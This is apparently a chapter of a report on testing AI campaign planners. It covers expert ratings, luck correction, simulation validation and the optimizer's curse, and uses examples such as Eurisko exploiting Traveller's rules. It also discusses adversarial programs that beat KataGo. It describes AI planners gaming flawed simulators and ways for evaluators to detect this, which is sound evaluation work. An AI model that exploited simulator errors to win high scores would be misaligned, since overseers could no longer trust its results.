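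The researchers took five attack scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the plans that human staffs had written for them. CADET then planned the same attacks, and a retired officer edited its output, changing no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. To hide each plan's origin, the researchers made a second version of each, tidying the human plans to look computer-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the machine plans. This gave 20 packages. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages chosen at random, never two from the same scenario.

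CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army quality. Each human plan took about 16 hours of staff time, compared with less than half an hour for CADET and its editor. Kott and colleagues concluded that the tool was much faster with no loss of quality.

The evidence for equal quality is weaker than the evidence for speed. Nine officers each graded four packages, for a total of 36 evaluations, or about 18 for each kind of plan. Individual grades had a standard deviation of about two points, so the difference between the averages has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points either way. CADET's plans could have been a full point better or worse without the test detecting it. The officers graded whether the plans were correct, feasible and complete, not their chance of beating the enemy. A human commander had supplied the main idea of every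 plan.

The officers' comments point to a more serious problem. Some strongly disliked the amount of detail in CADET's plans. They seem to have assumed that staff officers had wasted hours writing it, although the computer had produced it in almost no time. The officers were judging the plans by the habits of a human staff, and blinding could not prevent this because the unusual detail was in the plans themselves.

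The same thing can happen to a plan that is better than any the officers rating it could devise. Suppose their own best plan would win 50 per cent of the time. The AI strategist proposes one that would win 70 per cent of the time, but mostly through an enemy reaction that the officers don't foresee. They count only the ways of winning they can see, so they put its chances at 30 per cent and give it a low mark. They would give the same low mark to a plan that works only because of an error in the simulation that trained the system, so the two kinds of plan can't be told apart by their marks.

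Clausewitz warned critics against using the limits of their own minds as a standard, and gave an example from 1796. Napoleon abandoned his siege of Mantua to beat the Austrian army coming to relieve the city. Critics admired the victories and accepted the loss of the siege as unavoidable. Clausewitz thought Napoleon could have stayed behind fortified lines around Mantua, and that the city would probably have fallen soon. Instead it held out for six months. Commanders had often used such lines successfully under Louis XIV, but the method had gone so far out of fashion that nobody considered it. A panel of officers in 1796 would probably have rated Clausewitz's plan below Napoleon's.

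Raters are therefore more useful for finding specific faults than for giving an overall mark. If an officer objects that the trucks will run out of fuel on the fourth day, others can check that. If the officer doubts that the plan will work, the evaluator can ask which enemy move would defeat it and test that move in a wargame.

### Subtracting luck from a result

Poker researchers had a similar problem, because the cards affect the result of a hand so much that a weak program can beat a strong one over thousands of hands. Burch and colleagues' *AIVAT* (2016, formally published in 2018) introduced a correction called the action-informed value assessment tool. It needs a value function, which estimates the expected result at each stage of the game.

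For a single chance event, such as the deal of a card, the method works as follows:

1. Use the value function to estimate the expected result after each way the event could turn out.
2. Average these estimates, weighting each by its probability. This gives the expected result before the event.
3. When the event happens, subtract the expected result before it from the estimate after it. The difference is the luck term, which is positive for good luck and negative for bad.
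4. Add up the luck terms for the whole game and subtract the total from the actual result.

If the probabilities are right, the luck terms average zero over many games, so subtracting them does not change the player's average score, even if the value function is poor. A better value function makes the corrected scores vary less, so the evaluator needs fewer games.

The same steps apply to a campaign that scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose the chance of a storm is 0.3, and the plan's chance of winning is 0.4 with a storm and 0.8 without one. Before anyone knows the weather, the plan's chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the storm comes, the chance falls to 0.4, so the luck term is 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28. If the campaign is then lost, the corrected score is 0 − (−0.28) = 0.28.

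| Weather | Result | Probability of this case | Luck term | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Loss | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Storm | Win | 0.12 | −0.28 | 1.28 |
| No storm | Loss | 0.14 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| No storm | Win | 0.56 | +0.12 | 0.88 |

The scores are meant only for averaging, so a score can be 1.28 or −0.12 even though neither could be a probability. Weighted by how often each case occurs, they average 0.68, the plan's true chance of winning. The correction does not remove the penalty for depending on good weather. A different plan that won 75 per cent of the time in any weather would still average 0.75, and so would score higher.

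Besides correcting for the luck of the cards, AIVAT can correct for luck in a program's own random choices if the evaluator knows the program's strategy, including how often it bets or folds in each situation. It also averages over other cards the program could have held while playing the same way. *AIVAT* reports that these steps together cut the standard deviation to a third, so researchers need only about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction of 68 per cent in a million games that a program played against itself.

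Researchers still use the method. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, used a version that made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) deals with problems that approximate value functions can cause.

### Why the correction is weaker in war

A thirtyfold gain would solve much of the evaluator's problem, but the gain in the campaign example is far smaller. Correcting for the storm reduces the variance of the scores from 0.218 to 0.184, or by about 15 per cent, so 85 corrected campaigns give about as much information as 100 uncorrected ones. To gain as much as the poker researchers did, the evaluator would have to correct for nearly everything else that could decide the campaign.

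Poker researchers also know the exact probability of every card. In war, an evaluator can use weather records and equipment failure rates to estimate the probability of some events reasonably well, but nobody has good figures for how likely a key commander is to die or a codebook is to be captured. Errors in these probabilities bias the result. If the evaluator in the example puts the chance of a storm at 0.5 when it is really 0.3, the corrected scores average 0.60 instead of 0.68, and adding more campaigns does not reduce this bias.

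Errors in the estimated chances of winning do less harm over many campaigns, but an AI strategist's record will cover only a few. Suppose the evaluator has the right probability for the storm but thinks the plan would win 60 per cent of the time with it and 70 per cent without. Over many campaigns the corrected scores still average 0.68. But in a single campaign lost in a storm, the corrected score is 0.07 instead of 0.28. A short record therefore depends heavily on the model of war used to make the estimates. After a defeat, an evaluator could also be tempted to choose which misfortunes to count, and should therefore list them, with their probabilities, before the campaign starts.

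The enemy's decisions cause the most trouble, because predicting them is part of the strategist's job. Suppose the river crossing has a 0.8 chance of success if the enemy reserve goes north and 0.1 if it stays. The evaluator treats the reserve's movement as a chance event with a 0.7 probability of going north, so the plan's chance of success is 0.59. If the reserve stays and the crossing fails, the luck term is 0.1 − 0.59 = −0.49. Subtracting this from the result of 0 gives a corrected score of 0.49, even though the plan failed because the system misjudged the enemy. If the enemy has learned to recognise the feint and never moves the reserve, the plan will succeed only 10 per cent of the time, but its corrected scores will still average 0.59.

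Clausewitz would not have excused Napoleon's defeat in this way either, since he did not think Alexander's firmness was unpredictable. It is safer to let the score reflect the enemy's choices and correct it only for events that neither side controls. Even a storm may not qualify, because an enemy who reads the same forecast can wait for bad weather before attacking.

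## Validating and accrediting the simulations used as tests

To correct a campaign's result for luck, an evaluator has to estimate how likely the plan was to win. Because wars are rare, most of these estimates have to come from simulations, which can also score plans that nobody has executed. The scores are only useful if the simulation resembles war closely enough, so somebody has to check that first.

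### The US procedure

US rules for this check are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also called DoD Instruction 5000.61. They cover every simulation that supports the department's decisions, and the work has five parts:

1. The user writes a statement of the specific intended use: the class of problem, how the user will run the simulation, and which outputs matter.
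2. Developers verify the simulation by checking that the code and data match their own specifications.
3. Validators choose a referent, which is a body of knowledge about the real thing, such as measurements from a test range.
4. They validate the simulation by comparing it with the referent, to find out how accurately it represents the real world for the intended use.
5. An accreditation authority decides whether to certify the simulation for that use, and records the decision.

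DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, explains verification and validation using a program that should add two numbers. Verification checks that it adds them, and validation checks that the sum is correct. The guidance tells testers to compare a model's predictions with live data, if possible, before accrediting it, and to accredit it again for every new use. It also warns against averaging the comparison across different conditions, because the average hides where the model fails.

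The amount of evidence a simulation needs depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. Hall and Turner (2025), in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, describe how the US Navy validates and accredits simulations, using an imaginary trainer for missile crews as an example. If the simulated missile flies too far, crews will learn to fire at targets the real one cannot reach. Hall and Turner treat validation as gradually gathering evidence, after which someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

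Each armed service has final authority to validate models of its own forces, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency has that authority for models of foreign forces. This keeps the developer of an AI strategist from approving its own model of the enemy. But intelligence analysts know much more about some parts of an enemy than others. For example, they can count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but they have far less evidence for predicting how a general will react to a surprise river crossing.

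### An intended use for testing a campaign planner

The test office's sample statement of intended use is for a model that estimates how far a weapon lands from its target. A statement for testing an AI strategist would have to be longer and might read, "To estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how much the AI's plan changes the chance of success compared with a staff's plan, in campaigns of up to 60 days against a named enemy who is free to react, including when the AI found its plan by searching in a simulation."

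A simulation used to compare the AI's plan with the staff's has to predict only the difference between them, which makes it easier to validate. *Methodological Issues and Approaches*, a chapter of a 1998 National Research Council report on modelling human behaviour, requires a model's averages to rise and fall with the real ones for relative predictions, and also to equal them for absolute predictions. A simulation that makes every attack look 20 points too easy can therefore still rank two plans correctly, but it may rank them wrongly if the error favours the AI's plan more than the staff's.

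The last clause of the statement is the hardest to satisfy. Validators check a simulation under the conditions they expect users to need, and the test office lists using it outside those conditions as a common mistake. But an AI strategist that searches through millions of plans will often propose one unlike anything in the validators' data. The statement should also name the version of the planner, since a new version may search different kinds of plans. It should count disasters separately from ordinary defeats.

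Missile designers can fill in the referent by firing missiles. For a whole campaign, the only full referent is past wars.

### Combat models and past battles

The best-known combat models are the equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let x and y be the sizes of two armies. In Lanchester's square law, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

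dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −bx

Here a is the number of x's soldiers that one of y's soldiers puts out of action per day, and b is the number of y's soldiers that one of x's puts out of action per day. The quantity bx² − ay² therefore stays constant during the battle, so an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to fight to a draw. In the linear law, losses depend on the product of the two armies' sizes, as when both sides fire blindly into an area, and the outnumbered army needs soldiers only twice as effective.

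In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), J.H. Engel fitted the square law to the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, and the curve followed the daily American strength closely. But Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese. He knew only that they started with about 21,500 troops and that the Americans destroyed almost the whole garrison. He also estimated the law's attrition rates, a and b, from the same battle he used to test the law. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that the law would predict another battle.

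Researchers later assembled daily records for both sides at Kursk in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944–45. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted the Ardennes. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) tried many combinations of parameters on both battles. Several gave about equally good fits, but none fitted well, and for the Ardennes the equations explained only around 30 per cent of the variation in losses. Lucas and Dinges got a better fit for Kursk by counting only the troops who fought on each day. The linear law then explained 62 per cent of the variation, while the square law, which had appeared to fit Iwo Jima very well, explained only 29 per cent.

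Modern simulations also represent terrain, sensors and supply, so the failure of two short equations does not show that they fail too. But few people have checked whole campaign simulations against history. The US Army compared one, the Concepts Evaluation Model, with the Ardennes campaign. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls this one of the few real validations done outside the institute, and adds that the Army agency that used the model no longer does. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, a study published after the 1991 Gulf War, compared simulations with casualty records and found that the simulations did not reproduce significant patterns in the real rates.

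### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War was an unusually public test of casualty forecasts. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, officials and scholars estimated how many Americans would be killed or wounded in driving the Iraqi army out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects their estimates, and The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) gives the exact ranges forecast by Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution. Official US statistics put the losses at 148 killed in action and 467 wounded.

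| Forecast | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Central Command medical staff, as reported | Not public | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Joshua Epstein | Combat model | 3,344–16,059 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Barry Posen | Casualty rates from Normandy and Israel's wars | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| John Mearsheimer | Comparison of the two armies' quality | No figure | Under 1,000 |
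| Actual losses | | 615 | 148 |

The medical staff's forecast was more than 30 times too high, and even the bottom of Epstein's range was more than five times too high. Some official estimates from early in the crisis probably assumed a frontal attack by a much smaller force, a plan the commanders later abandoned. But the medical staff gave their figure in December, after the plan had changed.

Epstein told reporters the model was sound and the inputs were wrong. The Iraqis, he told the Los Angeles Times (1991), "didn't resist". This is a reasonable defence of the equations but would not help a commander who had relied on the forecast. Whether the enemy will fight is one of the main things a campaign planner has to predict, and a planner trained against the simulated Iraqis in Epstein's model would have prepared for a stronger defence than the real one.

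Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, found that the Third Army's planners greatly overestimated both casualties and the length of the 1991 Gulf War. The military historian Trevor Dupuy's organisation came much closer with a quantitative method drawn from historical data, so calculation in itself was not the problem. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* concludes that almost all the scholars guessed too high, but that they generally did better than the Pentagon. Because all these forecasts were of the same war, their errors count as closer to one failure than to a dozen.

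Edward Luttwak warned the Senate of thousands of deaths in a ground invasion, but said afterwards that he had withheld his real forecast because he wanted the military to rely on air power.

### When a model cannot be tested by its predictions

In the RAND paper *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that the Pentagon was building ever more elaborate models on a poor understanding of combat. It paid for software and computers but did little research into the events the software was supposed to represent, so many of the models' assumptions lacked good evidence.

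*Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), by James Hodges and James Dewar, gives the conditions for validating a model as a predictor. The situation must be observable and measurable, its structure must stay the same over time and across conditions that the model leaves out, and there must be enough data for real tests. Artillery fire meets these conditions, because the physics of shells doesn't change and gunners can fire thousands of them. An enemy general's decision to move a reserve doesn't meet them, because such decisions are rare and armies change their methods after each war.

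Hodges and Dewar allowed some uses for models that fail these conditions. One is the a fortiori argument, in which analysts make the doubtful assumptions unfavourable to the conclusion and check whether it still holds. An evaluator could assume that the enemy recognises the feint, the bridges arrive a day late and half the trucks break down. If the AI strategist's plan still beats the staff's plan, the reason cannot be that the simulation was too optimistic about these things. But the evaluator has to know which assumptions the plan relies on, and some of them may be hidden if the plan is opaque.

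### Why people are the weakest part

Most simulation errors that matter to a campaign planner are in how people are modelled. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that the best-validated military models were of human physiology and a few specific weapons. Few models of individual fighters or units had passed a statistical comparison with real data, and for many the only support was that their assumptions seemed reasonable. Developers often used expert judgement as their main source of data on behaviour, although the council thought it should be the last resort.

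Experts are also unreliable judges of the finished model. Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues (2002) report in *Validation of Human Behavior Representations* that experts often praised odd behaviour by simulated soldiers as distinctly "human" when a programming error had caused it.

Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, regard expert opinion as useful for finding faults in a model of human behaviour but insufficient to establish its validity. They would compare the model's behaviour with people's, but the usual statistical tests are designed to detect differences, so finding none does not show that the two are alike. A flexible model can also match one set of data by fitting its random noise, and then fail on the next set. The most demanding check they describe is to use the model to predict how people will behave in new conditions before its developers have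 seen any data from those conditions. The simulated enemy in a test of an AI strategist would have to pass this check, because it has to react to plans that nobody has tried.

Campbell and Bolton point out that some uses of a simulation require less realism than others. A simulated opponent may improve a trainee's skills even if it does not think like a real one. But if an evaluator uses that opponent to decide whether a plan would work, any unrealistic reaction can change the conclusion.

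Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, spoke about wargames on 30 November 2026. He said that the fog of war, meaning commanders' uncertainty about what is happening around them, is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hoped that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

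A persona is a model of human behaviour and would need the same validation. A language model can make a persona sound very convincing, so expert approval is weaker evidence than before. There is also little to compare a Chinese persona with, since China has not recently fought a major regional war that outsiders could observe.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a simulation that is right on average will mislead an evaluator who uses it to pick the best of many plans. It will score some plans too high and others too low, and the plan with the top score is likely to be one it scored too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

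A plan's score in a simulation is its true value plus the simulation's error. The error averages zero across all plans, but it averages more than zero for the plan with the highest score, because a large positive error is one way to reach the top. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 50 points out of 100, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring plan will on average score about 82, which is 32 points above its true value.

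Repeated runs average out the simulation's random variation, but they do not reduce e. That error comes from how the simulation represents the world, so it is the same in every run.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the scores towards what the evaluator expected beforehand. If true values vary between plans with standard deviation s and errors have standard deviation d, the evaluator should believe only a fraction s²/(s² + d²) of a plan's lead over the average. With s = 5 and d = 10, the fraction is one fifth. The top plan of 1,000 would then score about 86 on average but be worth about 57, which is still better than most plans. However, the evaluator needs to know the size of the errors to apply the formula, and that requires the missing real-world data.

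### Eurisko and the Traveller contests

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly among the plans and that the planner does not look for them. A program that searches hard enough may find a few very large errors. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave an early demonstration in 1981, when he entered a program called Eurisko in a national tournament for the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each entrant designed a space fleet within a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated many battles under the published rules, and Lenat reviewed its ideas and discarded the poor ones.

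Human players mostly chose modest numbers of large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward agile fleets. Eurisko won again, partly by destroying its own damaged ships to keep them from lowering the fleet's average agility. The organisers then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, and he withdrew. Lenat claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and gave Eurisko the rest.

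Eurisko's victories were genuine because the rules of the game determined the winner. An AI strategist that finds a similar gap in a simulation of war will get a high score for a plan that fails against a real enemy. The 1982 contest also suggests that patching a simulation is unreliable, since Eurisko found a new trick under the new rules. Reviewers could see that blowing up one's own ships was odd, but they might miss a trick in an opaque plan, such as sending out a supply convoy at an hour when the simulated enemy never patrols.

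### Second simulators, several models and physical trials

An evaluator can score the chosen plan in a second simulation that the planner has never used. If the two simulations' errors are independent, the new score is right on average, because the planner did not select for the second simulation's errors. But the two simulations may rely on the same doctrine, weapons data and intelligence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the 32-point overestimate remains.

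Under the US procedure, one agency has the final say on models of foreign forces, so two accredited simulations may well contain the same mistaken model of the enemy. To be useful, a second simulation would need a model of the enemy built by another team, perhaps an ally's, from different evidence.

The evaluator could instead average several simulations during the search. This reduces the errors, but the planner can still exploit errors that all the simulations share. The table shows how many points the best-looking plan is overrated by, on average, under the same assumptions as before and with a correlation of 0.5 between any two simulations.

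| Plans compared | One simulation | Average of four simulations, all used in the search | Retest in one unseen simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 26 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 38 | 24 |

One simulation withheld from the planner is more useful as a test than three extra ones that the planner can search. It becomes less useful if the developers see its scores and adjust the planner, or retest ten plans and keep the best, because they are then selecting for its errors too. Whoever runs it should keep its details and results from the developers. Several simulations are still worth having, because a plan that scores 85 in one and 30 in another probably relies on something the two represent differently, which the evaluator can then investigate.

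Physical trials eliminate some errors. Engineers can build the bridge at night in the rain and time it, and signallers can find out whether a jammer works in hilly country. If such physical matters account for 36 per cent of the variance in a simulation's errors, removing all of them would reduce the standard deviation from 10 points to 8, and the overrating among 1,000 plans from 32 points to 26. The rest of the error comes from people, and engineers can't learn from a trial on a friendly river whether the enemy would send its reserve north.

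### Why nuclear warheads are easier to certify

The United States relies on simulation to assess nuclear warheads that it cannot test in full. It halted explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and every year since the mid-1990s the directors of its weapons laboratories have assessed whether the warheads would still work. They compare the margin by which a warhead exceeds each requirement, such as the minimum energy needed to set off its second stage, with the uncertainty in that margin. If the margin is comfortably larger than the uncertainty, they can be confident that the warhead would work without exploding one.

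The laboratories can check their codes against data from more than 1,000 past explosions. They also take sample warheads apart to look for ageing, and run materials experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Most of the warheads are designs the laboratories once tested, so the simulations do not have to predict far beyond the data.

Someone evaluating an AI strategist has less of each of these advantages. Past campaigns are few, and their records are incomplete. An enemy may study the test and change its behaviour, which ageing plutonium cannot do. And the more original a campaign plan is, the less it resembles anything in the data. The warhead programme shows that people can responsibly certify something they no longer test in full, but they could do so because they had already done the full tests.

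### Automated plan checking in 2026

Researchers are now automating the testing of plans as well as the planning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, built a system in which language models write a plan for bombers and fighters to attack a defended command centre. A separate model then controls the defences and tries to defeat the plan. They call this plan verification, but in the US procedure verification means testing the software, not the plan. The battles take place on a two-dimensional map and last at most 20 simulated seconds, so they are tactical fights, far smaller than campaigns.

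In a test against a basic opponent, the system's plans succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for plans that one language model wrote in a single step. The choice of opponent affected the success rate more. Plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for an easy scenario succeeded in 100 per cent of runs when another language model controlled the defences, 59 per cent against the basic opponent, and 48 per cent against the opponent that Huang and colleagues had trained. An evaluator who knew only one of these results could have badly misjudged the plans.

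Huang and colleagues take the lower success rates as a sign that their opponent makes a better test. It is a stricter test, but they did not compare it with real air defences, so nobody knows whether it is more accurate. They also trained the opponent on data from the simulator that scores the plans. If that simulator makes aircraft too easy to hit, the opponent will have learned to exploit the error.

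The study also ranked seven plans by simulation and by human experts. The two rankings differed only in the order of the top two plans. Huang and colleagues treat this difference as evidence that experts cannot replace simulation, but the simulation could equally have been wrong. Against the trained opponent, Plan 7 had the highest success rate, at 73 per cent, yet the simulation ranking puts a Plan 7 last and lists it as having failed. The ranking also counts losses, ammunition and departures from the planned route, which could explain a low position but not a failure. Unless the numbering changed between experiments, these results are inconsistent, and the simulation's output also needs to be checked.

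The Pentagon wants such tools on a much larger scale. The Department of War (2026) set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in its AI strategy, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to 9 January. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between those who develop simulations and those who use them in operations, according to the project list that garymarklevin's *AI AND THE DOD* reproduces. Another, the Agent Network, covers campaign planning. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that project leaders must demonstrate progress monthly from July 2026.

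Fast feedback is useful for developing a planner, but it can make a test less reliable. If the Agent Network's developers tune their planner on simulations from Ender's Foundry, high scores in those simulations will be subject to the optimizer's curse. The department would need to reserve at least one simulation for testing only.

Other projects also aim at speed. The Defense Innovation Unit's *All Players*, a call for proposals that closed in June 2026, states that the department cannot "rehearse, validate and iterate" its operational plans at the scale and speed it needs. In August, the software company Code Metal won a contract for this kind of work (Fore, 2026, *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*). Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract* explains that the money is for WarMatrix, an Air Force platform that links older simulations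 so that staffs can develop and evaluate courses of action in hours instead of months. Linking trusted simulations creates a new one, which under the 2024 instruction needs its own accreditation for each use.

The National Research Council warned that validating a model often takes a team several years. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach to AI, reports that the department has sharply cut its central efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems.

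## Wargames against human and machine opponents

In a wargame, the AI strategist commands one side, and a person or another program commands the other and tries to win. This opponent replaces the simulated enemy, which is usually the weakest part of a model of war, and can react to a plan that nobody has tried before. But it is still only a stand-in for the real enemy, and the result also depends on how the game is adjudicated.

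### What a game can prove

Many professional wargamers would object to using games as a test of anything. In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a US Army staff college monograph, Hanson (2016) tells commanders not to treat a win in a wargame as "validation" of a plan. He considers a game successful if the staff finds and fixes faults in its plan, even if its side loses. He cites the wargaming theorists Robert Rubel, who wrote that wargames "produce insights, not proofs", and Peter Perla, who wrote that gaming can help people ask the right questions even if they never learn the right answers.

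In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the US Naval War College's wargaming department, argue that games provide insight through what players do when something unexpected happens, such as the loss of a carrier. They think it is a basic mistake to expect statistically significant forecasts from a game.

These writers are mostly thinking of a human staff that plays its plan a few times and remembers each game. An AI strategist can play the same scenario thousands of times without remembering earlier games, so an evaluator can measure how often it beats a given opponent under given rules. Playing more games makes this measurement more precise, but it does not show whether the rules and the opponent resemble a real war, so the wargamers' objection still holds on that point.

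A loss can also prove more than a win. If the opponent defeats a plan with a move that a real enemy could make, that single game has exposed a weakness in the plan, whereas a win shows only that this opponent did not find one.

### Scenarios, sides and opponents

The evaluator should fix the scenarios, the number of games and the scoring before the first move. The scenarios should cover the wars the government might use the system for, including ones that start at a bad time. As a baseline, competent human staffs should play the same scenarios against the same opponents.

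Some scenarios favour one side. Marine Corps University deals with this in the Commandant's Cup, a tournament for human players, by using mirrored matches, in which two opponents play two games at once and each plays a different side in each game. Suppose the stronger side in a scenario wins 80 per cent of games between equal players. An AI that plays only that side and wins 80 per cent of the time is no better than its opponents. If it wins 88 per cent of games from the strong side and 36 per cent from the weak one, it averages 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a player equal to its opponents.

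After the first round, the tournament pairs players by their earlier results, so an AI strategist would face harder opponents as it kept winning. Its raw win rate would then understate its skill, and the evaluator would need a rating that accounts for each opponent's strength.

The opponents should know the enemy they represent and be independent of the plan's author. Hanson describes a Japanese game of September 1942 in which the enemy players were naval intelligence officers whom the United States had interned in Washington when the war began. The naval staff kept them away from outside information until the game was over. Machine opponents should be chosen with the same care, because beating a language model may be a low standard. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that when a German project simulated 5,000 fights between uncrewed fleets, tactics from language models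 usually lost to those from specialised AI agents.

Some opponents should be assigned only to find the AI strategist's weaknesses, because ordinary games can miss them. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that a program they had trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. Amateurs could easily beat the exploiting program, yet ordinary matches against strong players had not revealed KataGo's flaw.

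An exploiter needs many attempts against the same version of the AI strategist, and the evaluator should report its results separately from the ordinary win rate. Compton and colleagues warn that players who face a computer model may learn to "beat the machine" instead of the enemy. Beating the machine is the purpose of testing an AI strategist, but someone has to check whether each winning trick reveals a weakness in the strategist or only a fault in the simulator, such as letting ships sail through a minefield.

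As with real campaigns, the score should separate disasters from ordinary defeats. Breaches of the law of war and refusals to produce a plan should also each be counted separately.

### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps has organised a public tournament in which people play against a military AI made by the company Strategy Robot. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported that it would run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. No results were public in the tournament's first days. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The Marine Corps describes the AI as unscripted and says it uses game theory to produce courses of action and adapt them during play.

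The design has some of the features of a good trial. The top players win prizes, so all players have a reason to look for weaknesses, and four months is long enough to find some. Players can also question a language model about data from their own games.

The results will be harder to use as evidence about campaign planning. The tournament uses Command Professional Edition, which Marine Corps University's catalogue describes as mainly tactical and operational in scale. The players are volunteers, so a high win rate for the AI might reflect weak opposition. Harper gives no scoring rule, and does not say how many scenarios there are or whether the AI plays both sides. An evaluator would need these details and the results of expert players against each other in the same scenarios. Foreign militaries could also learn from any games the organisers publish.

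### Why 10,000 runs may be worth 66 games

Games between programs are cheap, so a small test can easily look like a large one. Suppose an AI strategist plays 20 scenarios 500 times each and wins 70 per cent of the 10,000 games. Results from the same scenario resemble each other, because the same terrain and forces help the same side every time. If any two games in a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, and the scenarios are independent of each other, the effective sample size is

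10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.3) = 10,000 / 150.7 ≈ 66.

The margin of error on the 70 per cent win rate would be about one percentage point either way with 10,000 independent games, but with 66 it is about 11 points. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. With an average win rate of 70 per cent, it means that win rates vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

| Design | Total games | Equivalent independent games |
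|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 10 runs each | 200 | 54 |
| 20 scenarios, 500 runs each | 10,000 | 66 |
| 20 scenarios, 50,000 runs each | 1,000,000 | 67 |
| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 200 | 200 |
| 200 scenarios, 50 runs each | 10,000 | 637 |

Almost all the gain comes from adding scenarios. Playing 200 games across 200 scenarios is worth three times as much as playing a million games across 20 scenarios.

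The figure of 66 applies when the evaluator wants to predict how the system will do in a new scenario. If the government cared only about those 20 scenarios, the 10,000 runs would measure the system's performance in them very precisely. The number is probably below 66, because scenarios that one team wrote for one simulator share assumptions about the enemy and so are not fully independent.

### Umpires who overruled the enemy

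Wargames use three main methods of adjudication. Rigid adjudication determines results with tables and dice, free adjudication leaves them to an expert umpire's judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication starts from the tables but lets the umpire change the result. Any umpire has great power over a game, because the players can respond only to the results the umpire announces. Two famous games went wrong because umpires used this power to protect a plan.

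In early May 1942, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's staff wargamed his plan to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and destroy the carriers that came to defend it. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, was the chief umpire. Hanson recounts that the officer playing the Americans brought his carriers up earlier than expected and badly damaged the Japanese carriers from the flank. An umpire ruled the move impossible and removed the American carriers, despite the player's tearful protests. In the real battle a month later, American carriers attacked at about the same time and place as in the game, and Japan lost four carriers.

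A second ruling concerned American bombers based on Midway. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, gave them nine hits, which sank the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank, and later returned the *Kaga* to play for the next stage of the campaign.

Historians disagree about this second ruling. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully attribute it to Japanese overconfidence in *Shattered Sword*. Hanson replies that Ugaki had the right to correct the result, since high-altitude bombers rarely hit ships. He thinks the staff's unforgivable error was never working out what to do if the American fleet arrived early or its aircraft got through.

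Historians also dispute the sources. Many details of the game come from a book by Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, and Parshall and Tully accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting the battle to suit himself. During the game, officers worried that the carriers' radios would miss enemy signals, and Yamamoto rejected their proposals to reposition his flagship as a relay. The historian Dallas Isom considers Yamamoto's later assumption that the carriers had received a warning one of the worst blunders of the battle, but Parshall and Tully believe the carriers' radios could have picked up the warning.

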